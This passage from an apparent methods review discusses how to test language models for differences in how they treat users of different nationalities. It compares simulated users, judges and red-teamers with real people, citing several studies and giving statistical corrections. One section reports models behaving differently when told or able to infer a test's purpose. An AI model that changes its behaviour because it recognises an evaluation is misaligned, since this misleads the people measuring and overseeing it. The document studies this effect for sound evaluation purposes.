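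Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change when they told agents only that they were in an evaluation. Telling them what the evaluation measured changed their behaviour considerably, improving it when the description was right and worsening it when it was wrong. This could matter a great deal for persona tests, because a remark about nationality hints at the test's purpose. A model might try to treat everyone alike if it interprets the prompt as a fairness test, but refuse more if it interprets the same prompt as an attempt to extract stereotypes.

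Bose's experiments on gpt-oss-120B also show that revealing a test's purpose can change one behaviour without changing another. One experiment was based on a famous conformity study in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others agree on a wrong answer. The model went along with the group 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the study, and never when it didn't. The rate for two Llama models was near zero either way. Naming the study made no difference to gpt-oss-120B in another experiment, on whether people stick with a failing project because they've already spent money on it.

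Bose told the model which study it was in, so these results don't show whether it would have recognised the study on its own. Asking the model wouldn't settle this either. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that a question such as "Does this look like a test?" suggests to the model that it is being tested.

A tester can get around this by measuring the effect of the knowledge instead of the knowledge itself. The tester runs the Moroccan and Finnish prompts twice, once as they are and once with a line saying that the test checks for equal treatment of nationalities, and calculates

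(Moroccan − Finnish refusal rate without the line) − (Moroccan − Finnish refusal rate with the line).

If the gap is 6 points without the line and 1 point with it, the result is 5 points. The model treats the two users more equally when it is told the test's purpose, so a persona test will probably understate the difference if the model can infer its purpose. A result near zero could mean either that the line has no effect or that the model had already inferred the purpose from the nationality alone, so the line added no information.

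## Do simulated users and judges agree with real ones?

A few studies have compared simulated people with real ones in tasks closer to a safety test than surveys are, such as talking to an AI agent or judging a chatbot's reply. They examine users, judges and testers separately, and none measured whether simulated and real users receive the same refusals.

### Customers in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers of an online shop with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each customer had to get an AI customer service agent to do something, such as exchange a keyboard or change an order. The tasks came from τ-Bench, a widely used test of agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. A task succeeded if the agent left the shop's database in exactly the right state and told the customer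 everything the task required. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was the agent throughout and also played the simulated customers in the main comparison.

The researchers first ran the tasks five times with simulated customers and sorted them into six levels, from no successes in five attempts to five. They picked three tasks from each level, 18 in all, and each participant attempted four. To compare the two kinds of customer, they calculated

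calibration error = Σ_i w_i |h_i − s_i|,

where h_i is the success rate with human customers at level i, s_i is the rate with simulated customers, and w_i is the share of the human attempts made at that level. A score of 0 means that the simulation predicted the human success rate exactly at every level.

Real Americans succeeded 45.2% of the time overall, fairly close to the simulated customers' 50%. The calibration error was still 15.1 points, because the simulation underestimated real success at some of the six simulated success rates and overestimated it at others. Real Americans completed 30.8% of the tasks that simulated customers had never completed, but only 39.0% of those that simulated customers had completed 60% of the time. If all six rates have equal weight, these two contribute (30.8 + 21.0)/6, or 8.6 of the 15.1 points.

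Outside the United States, Seshadri and colleagues recruited only people aged 18 to 34, so the table covers only that age group, with about 40 participants per row.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, white, standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, black, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

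Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, but they did between the two American groups when the researchers included all ages. The rate was 50.6% for speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English. This difference, the largest in the study, would not appear in national averages.

### How much of the error is chance?

Even a perfect simulated customer would not score 0 on this measure. Forty people attempting four tasks each make only about 27 attempts per level, so the observed success rate typically differs from the true one by 7 or 8 points.

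The way the researchers sorted tasks into difficulty levels adds to the error. A task that succeeds 20% of the time with simulated customers has a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row, which would put it in the hardest group. Real customers would then seem to do better than expected on it, but so would the same simulated customers if they tried again. The reverse happens with the easiest tasks. This could explain part of the pattern, but not why African American English speakers fell about 10 points short of the simulated average, because that gap is measured over all the tasks.

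The difference between 13.0 and 18.9 is therefore weak evidence that the simulation represents white Americans better than Indians. The significance tests that Seshadri and colleagues describe cover success rates, not calibration errors. A second batch of simulated conversations on the same 18 tasks would show how large the error is when the simulation is compared with itself.

### Adding a name and a city

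The simulated customers in the main comparison had no nationality, and the researchers had removed the invented names that came with the tasks. In a follow-up, they gave each customer a home city and a first name typical of their country, with prompts such as "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India."

With the persona, the calibration error for Indians fell by 7.9 points, from 18.9 to 11.0. It rose by only 0.5 for Nigerians, but by 8.6 for Kenyans, from 15.6 to 24.2. A tester who tried the persona only on Indians would have concluded that it improves calibration and missed the harm for Kenyans.

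The improvement for India may have little to do with the persona's nationality. Simulated customers used polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for real ones. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to use such phrases sparingly, without giving them a nationality, the error fell by 6.2 points for Indians and 4.2 for Kenyans. For Indians, this was nearly as large a reduction as the one from adding a name and a city. The politeness instruction also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, so some of the change in either experiment may come from re-sorting the tasks.

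The researchers noticed no cultural references or typical national expressions in the national personas' conversations, yet the simulated success rates were 55.6% for India, 51.1% for Kenya and 47.8% for Nigeria. That range of 7.8 points is wider than the 2.7 points between the real groups. But the simulated rates varied by about 4 to 6 points from run to run, so the extra width could be chance.

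### What carries over to safety tests

Shopping tasks show that simulated users behave differently from real ones even when both want the same thing. But a tester can't use these tasks to estimate how often a model will refuse a Kenyan's question about medicines.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real ones, and decided who was at fault in each. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the real ones, and the user alone in 40.0% and 62.2%. Real users misunderstood the task, expressed themselves ambiguously or did only part of what the instructions asked. In a test of false refusals, a simulated user who clearly explains a harmless purpose could get an answer where a real user who forgot to mention it would not.

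Real and simulated users may also react differently to a first reply. Simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for human customers and 4.3% for Nigerians. If a model hedges, a user who asks a follow-up question may still get the information. If simulated users ask too many questions, a test could therefore underestimate how often real users leave without an answer.

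The agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This gap is larger than any between the real participants from different countries, though the newer model may have seen the tasks during training. Safety testers who simulate users should therefore try at least two models as the user.

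The human data have limits too. Participants took their requests from a script, so the study shows how people word a request they are given, not what they would ask a chatbot for on their own. All the conversations were in English.

### Raters who disagree

Testing whether a persona judge reacts to a text as people do requires a record of what real people think is unsafe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides one from 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States. The raters read 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They then answered 24 questions about the chatbot's last message, such as whether it could cause serious harm, incite hatred or spread misinformation.

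Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, while most such projects collect three to five. The extra ratings make comparisons between countries more reliable. Suppose 40% of raters in both countries would call a reply unsafe. With 65 ratings split evenly between the countries, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 24 percentage points between them. With five raters per country, the gap could reach about 60 points, so it would be impossible to tell whether a persona judge that disagreed with the raters was right.

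Raters from the same country also disagree with one another. Aroyo and colleagues had 123 Americans rate a second set of 350 conversations. After careless raters were removed, just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Safety specialists labeled the same conversations and disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of them. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the specialists said unsafe and the majority said safe.

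A persona judge that perfectly reproduced the public's majority view would let through many replies that specialists want blocked, so it could not match both groups. Before measuring the accuracy of a simulated Indian judge, a tester has to decide whether it should match Indian users or Indian safety experts, and whether a worried minority should count.

### Can models predict the ratings?

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, included the Indian and American ratings among 20 datasets of human answers. They tested how well 45 models predicted the share of a group that would choose each option. The score compares the model's error with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

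S = 100 × (1 − distance(P, Q) / distance(P, U)).

P is the human distribution, Q the model's prediction and U the uniform guess. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Suppose 60% of raters call a reply safe, 33% unsafe and 7% are unsure, while the model predicts 80%, 15% and 5%. The model's distance is 0.20, the uniform guess's is 0.267, and the score is 25. (For stability, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance of the uniform guess over a whole dataset.)

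The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on the whole benchmark, and ten models did worse than the uniform guess. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do better, because scores rose with model size and, among eight models, correlated at 0.94 with a test of knowledge and reasoning. Giving a model more time to reason didn't help.

The safety ratings were moderately hard to predict. The models' errors were about as large as on surveys of European and Latin American opinion, in an analysis that pooled the models and allowed for how much people disagreed on each question.

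Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and became a loss at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means an even split between all the options. A reply that 60% of people rate safe, 33% rate unsafe and 7% are unsure about has a value of 0.78. On replies this contested, the training may barely improve a model's predictions of what people think, even though it makes the model easier to use as a judge.

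The benchmark doesn't show how nationality affects safety judgements, because the prompt for these ratings described the group only as crowd workers and didn't mention India or the United States. Hu and colleagues tested specific groups on five opinion surveys, choosing questions on which groups differed strongly. The five best models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when predicting a specific group than when predicting the general population. That comparison changes both the prompt and the people being predicted, so it can't show what a label adds. A direct test would have a model predict the Indian raters' answers twice, once with their nationality in the prompt and once without it. Aroyo and colleagues have published the ratings needed for this test.

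### Judges with regional knowledge

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested persona judges on content whose harm depends on culture. It includes 10,709 prompts for image generators that describe ordinary-looking scenes with an offensive meaning in one of six regions. One prompt describes a smiling tourist holding up two fingers with the back of his hand to the camera, an insult in Britain. Another 2,648 prompts serve as controls and describe scenes that anyone would recognise as harmful, such as an armed robbery.

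Qwen3.5-27B played all seven judges, one for each of the six regions and a culture-blind judge with no regional background. In the main experiment, the judges read descriptions of the scenes instead of seeing the pictures, and rated how strongly each scene showed a named type of harm from 0 to 10. Judges from the region where a scene was offensive gave it 7.74 on average, while the culture-blind judge gave 6.92. On the controls, their averages were almost equal, at 6.63 and 6.65, so the regional judges weren't simply harsher.

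Each of these personas was a cultural anthropologist of the region and came with a paragraph about its history, taboos and coded references. To test whether that knowledge mattered, Jang and colleagues gave the East Asian judge the European paragraph instead of its own. Its average score on East Asian scenes fell from 7.67 to 7.16, below the 7.45 that the model gave with no regional knowledge, so presenting the judge as an expert wasn't enough. A tester who writes only "rate this as a Korean would" can't assume the same benefit, because that prompt adds no knowledge to what the model already associates with Korea.

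The persona judges were also told to consider coded and symbolic meanings, but the culture-blind judge was not. In a pilot with 120 prompts, the researchers gave every judge that instruction and told the persona judges not to inflate their scores. The gap between the regional and culture-blind judges was then −0.10, compared with +0.59 without these two changes. Telling an ordinary judge to look for hidden meanings may therefore have much of the effect of giving it a cultural persona.

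The regional judges rated scenes from their own region 0.85 points higher than the other five judges did on average, which puts the others at about 6.89. That is high for scenes the researchers designed to look unremarkable outside the target region. Naming the type of harm may have led every judge to find some, or the model may have recognised the hidden meanings whatever persona it had. Either way, these scores are hard to read as the reactions of people from those regions.

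### What the native speakers confirmed

Real people checked the material in two stages. First, pairs of student researchers, including at least one native speaker from the region, approved each symbol or gesture before Jang and colleagues used it. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Then 26 people from outside the research team reviewed the finished prompts. At least one native speaker read each prompt, and Jang and colleagues dropped those that the reviewer didn't confirm as harmful.

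The review supports the claim that the scenes can offend, but it doesn't validate the scores. The reviewers confirmed or rejected prompts, while the judges scored them from 0 to 10. Without human scores on the same scale, a tester can't tell whether 7.74 or 6.92 is closer to what people in the region would give.

The review also removed the prompts that would have revealed false alarms. Every scene left in the collection, including the controls, is harmful to somebody, so a persona judge that flagged half of all holiday photographs as insulting would not score any worse. A deployed filter with the same fault would block harmless pictures, probably most often for the people whose culture the judge was meant to represent.

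A region is also a coarse unit. Two participants from Germany and one from Poland checked the European prompts. They may know the British two-finger insult, but they didn't grow up with it. Two Egyptians and one person from the United Arab Emirates covered the Middle East. South America had one participant from Brazil and one from Argentina for a set of 1,893 prompts. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their regions is a single culture and that no checker was an insider everywhere in a region.

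### Simulated testers and real ones

Personas can also help to write the test itself. For *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that rewrites test prompts from the viewpoint of a described person, and watched 11 professional AI evaluators use it. They found that personas could be "fairly stereotypical" and were far from covering real expertise and experience. One participant said that most of the rewritten prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson had measured the same fault in simulated answers about identity.

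The participants still found the prompts useful for suggesting directions nobody had thought of. They broadly agreed that the tool should not replace human testers, though two saw it as a cheap alternative when none are available. Another said its proper use depends on whether testers are looking for weaknesses to deliberate attacks or for problems in everyday use. An unnatural prompt, like an unrealistic cue, is good enough for the first purpose but not the second.

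People seem to have contributed mainly by editing prompts after the persona had been used to rewrite them. Participants who edited the rewritten prompts more found more failures (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas found fewer (−0.68). With 11 participants, these figures are very uncertain, and time may explain both, because writing more personas left less time for editing. The figures don't support the idea that a longer list of nationalities makes a better test.

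All but one of the participants wrote a persona based on themselves, and they were also more reluctant to pursue harmful content in the first person than through an invented character. Deng and colleagues think the distance of an invented character could protect testers from distress, but warn that it may also make the prompts less true to real users' experience.

Their guidelines for personas address the stereotypes directly:

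- Describe a person's circumstances, such as working a night shift or caring for a parent, and not what the group is supposedly like.
- Where the stakes are high, have someone from the community review the persona, or preferably help to write it.
- Check the whole collection of personas regularly for who is missing and how it depicts those who are there.

Deng and colleagues also recommend that testers report the personas that found no problem along with those that did. Otherwise a report can read like a ranking of which identities make the best attackers, when its purpose is to find out whether the model protects everyone equally. They leave testing these recommendations to future work.

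Human testers from the relevant countries don't write from an outsider's perspective, but their results can still contain errors. In Singapore's 2024 red-teaming exercise, trained annotators accepted only about 60% of the responses that testers had flagged as biased. In the joint exercise by Singapore and eight partners, speakers of each language reviewed the models' replies, but Farsi had only one evaluator. A fluent reader can catch a mistranslation or an odd refusal that an automatic judge overlooks, but without a second reader, it is unclear whether the results reflect that person's standards or how the models behave in Farsi.

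### Cost, coverage and error

Personas produce judgements much faster than people do. The model used by Jang and colleagues made 93,499 judgements in about three hours on six graphics processors. In the American part of Aroyo and colleagues' study, raters took a median of two minutes per conversation, so the 123 people who each rated 350 conversations must have spent roughly 1,400 hours in total.

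Simulated and real users are harder to compare on coverage. A tester can write a persona for any country, whereas Seshadri and colleagues had to recruit Nigerians through personal contacts because their usual platform had too few, and they found no older participants outside the United States. But the model may have learned little about that country, and the tester can't tell this from the prompt. Recruitment gaps are easier to spot, because a reader can see that a study had 40 young Kenyans and no old ones.

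The two sources also make different kinds of error. People get tired, misread questions and click at random. Aroyo and colleagues flagged 19 of their 123 American raters and 13 of the 173 in the two-country group as unreliable. Many such errors cancel out when a tester averages over enough people. A persona judge's errors mostly don't, because every run uses the same model. For an average of n ratings,

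expected squared error = b² + σ²/n,

where b is the bias that all the ratings share and σ is the spread of individual ratings around their common average. Suppose a simulated Moroccan judge rates posts half a point too low. Running it 10,000 times leaves an error of half a point. If real Moroccans' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and no shared bias, the average of nine people has the same typical error (1.5/√9 = 0.5), and a tenth person reduces it. Real samples can have a shared bias too, for instance if everyone recruited is young and speaks English.

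Testers can combine the two by using people to measure the persona's bias. The persona rates every post, people rate a random sample, and the tester calculates

corrected average = persona's average on all posts + average of (human − persona) on the sample.

Suppose the persona's ratings of 5,000 posts average 3.4, and people rate 200 of those posts an average of 0.5 lower than the persona does. The corrected average is 2.9. The persona helps more when its ratings closely track human ratings from post to post. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and their differences from the persona's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, people would have to rate about 310 posts to get the same precision without the persona, so using it saves about a third of the human work. If the differences vary more than the human ratings do, the persona makes the estimate less precise than human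 ratings alone, and the tester should leave it out.

The correction has to be measured in the same country, and on the same kind of content, as the test it is applied to. Adding a name and a city to the persona made simulated customers match real people better in India but worse in Kenya, so a correction measured in India could adjust Kenyan results in the wrong direction.
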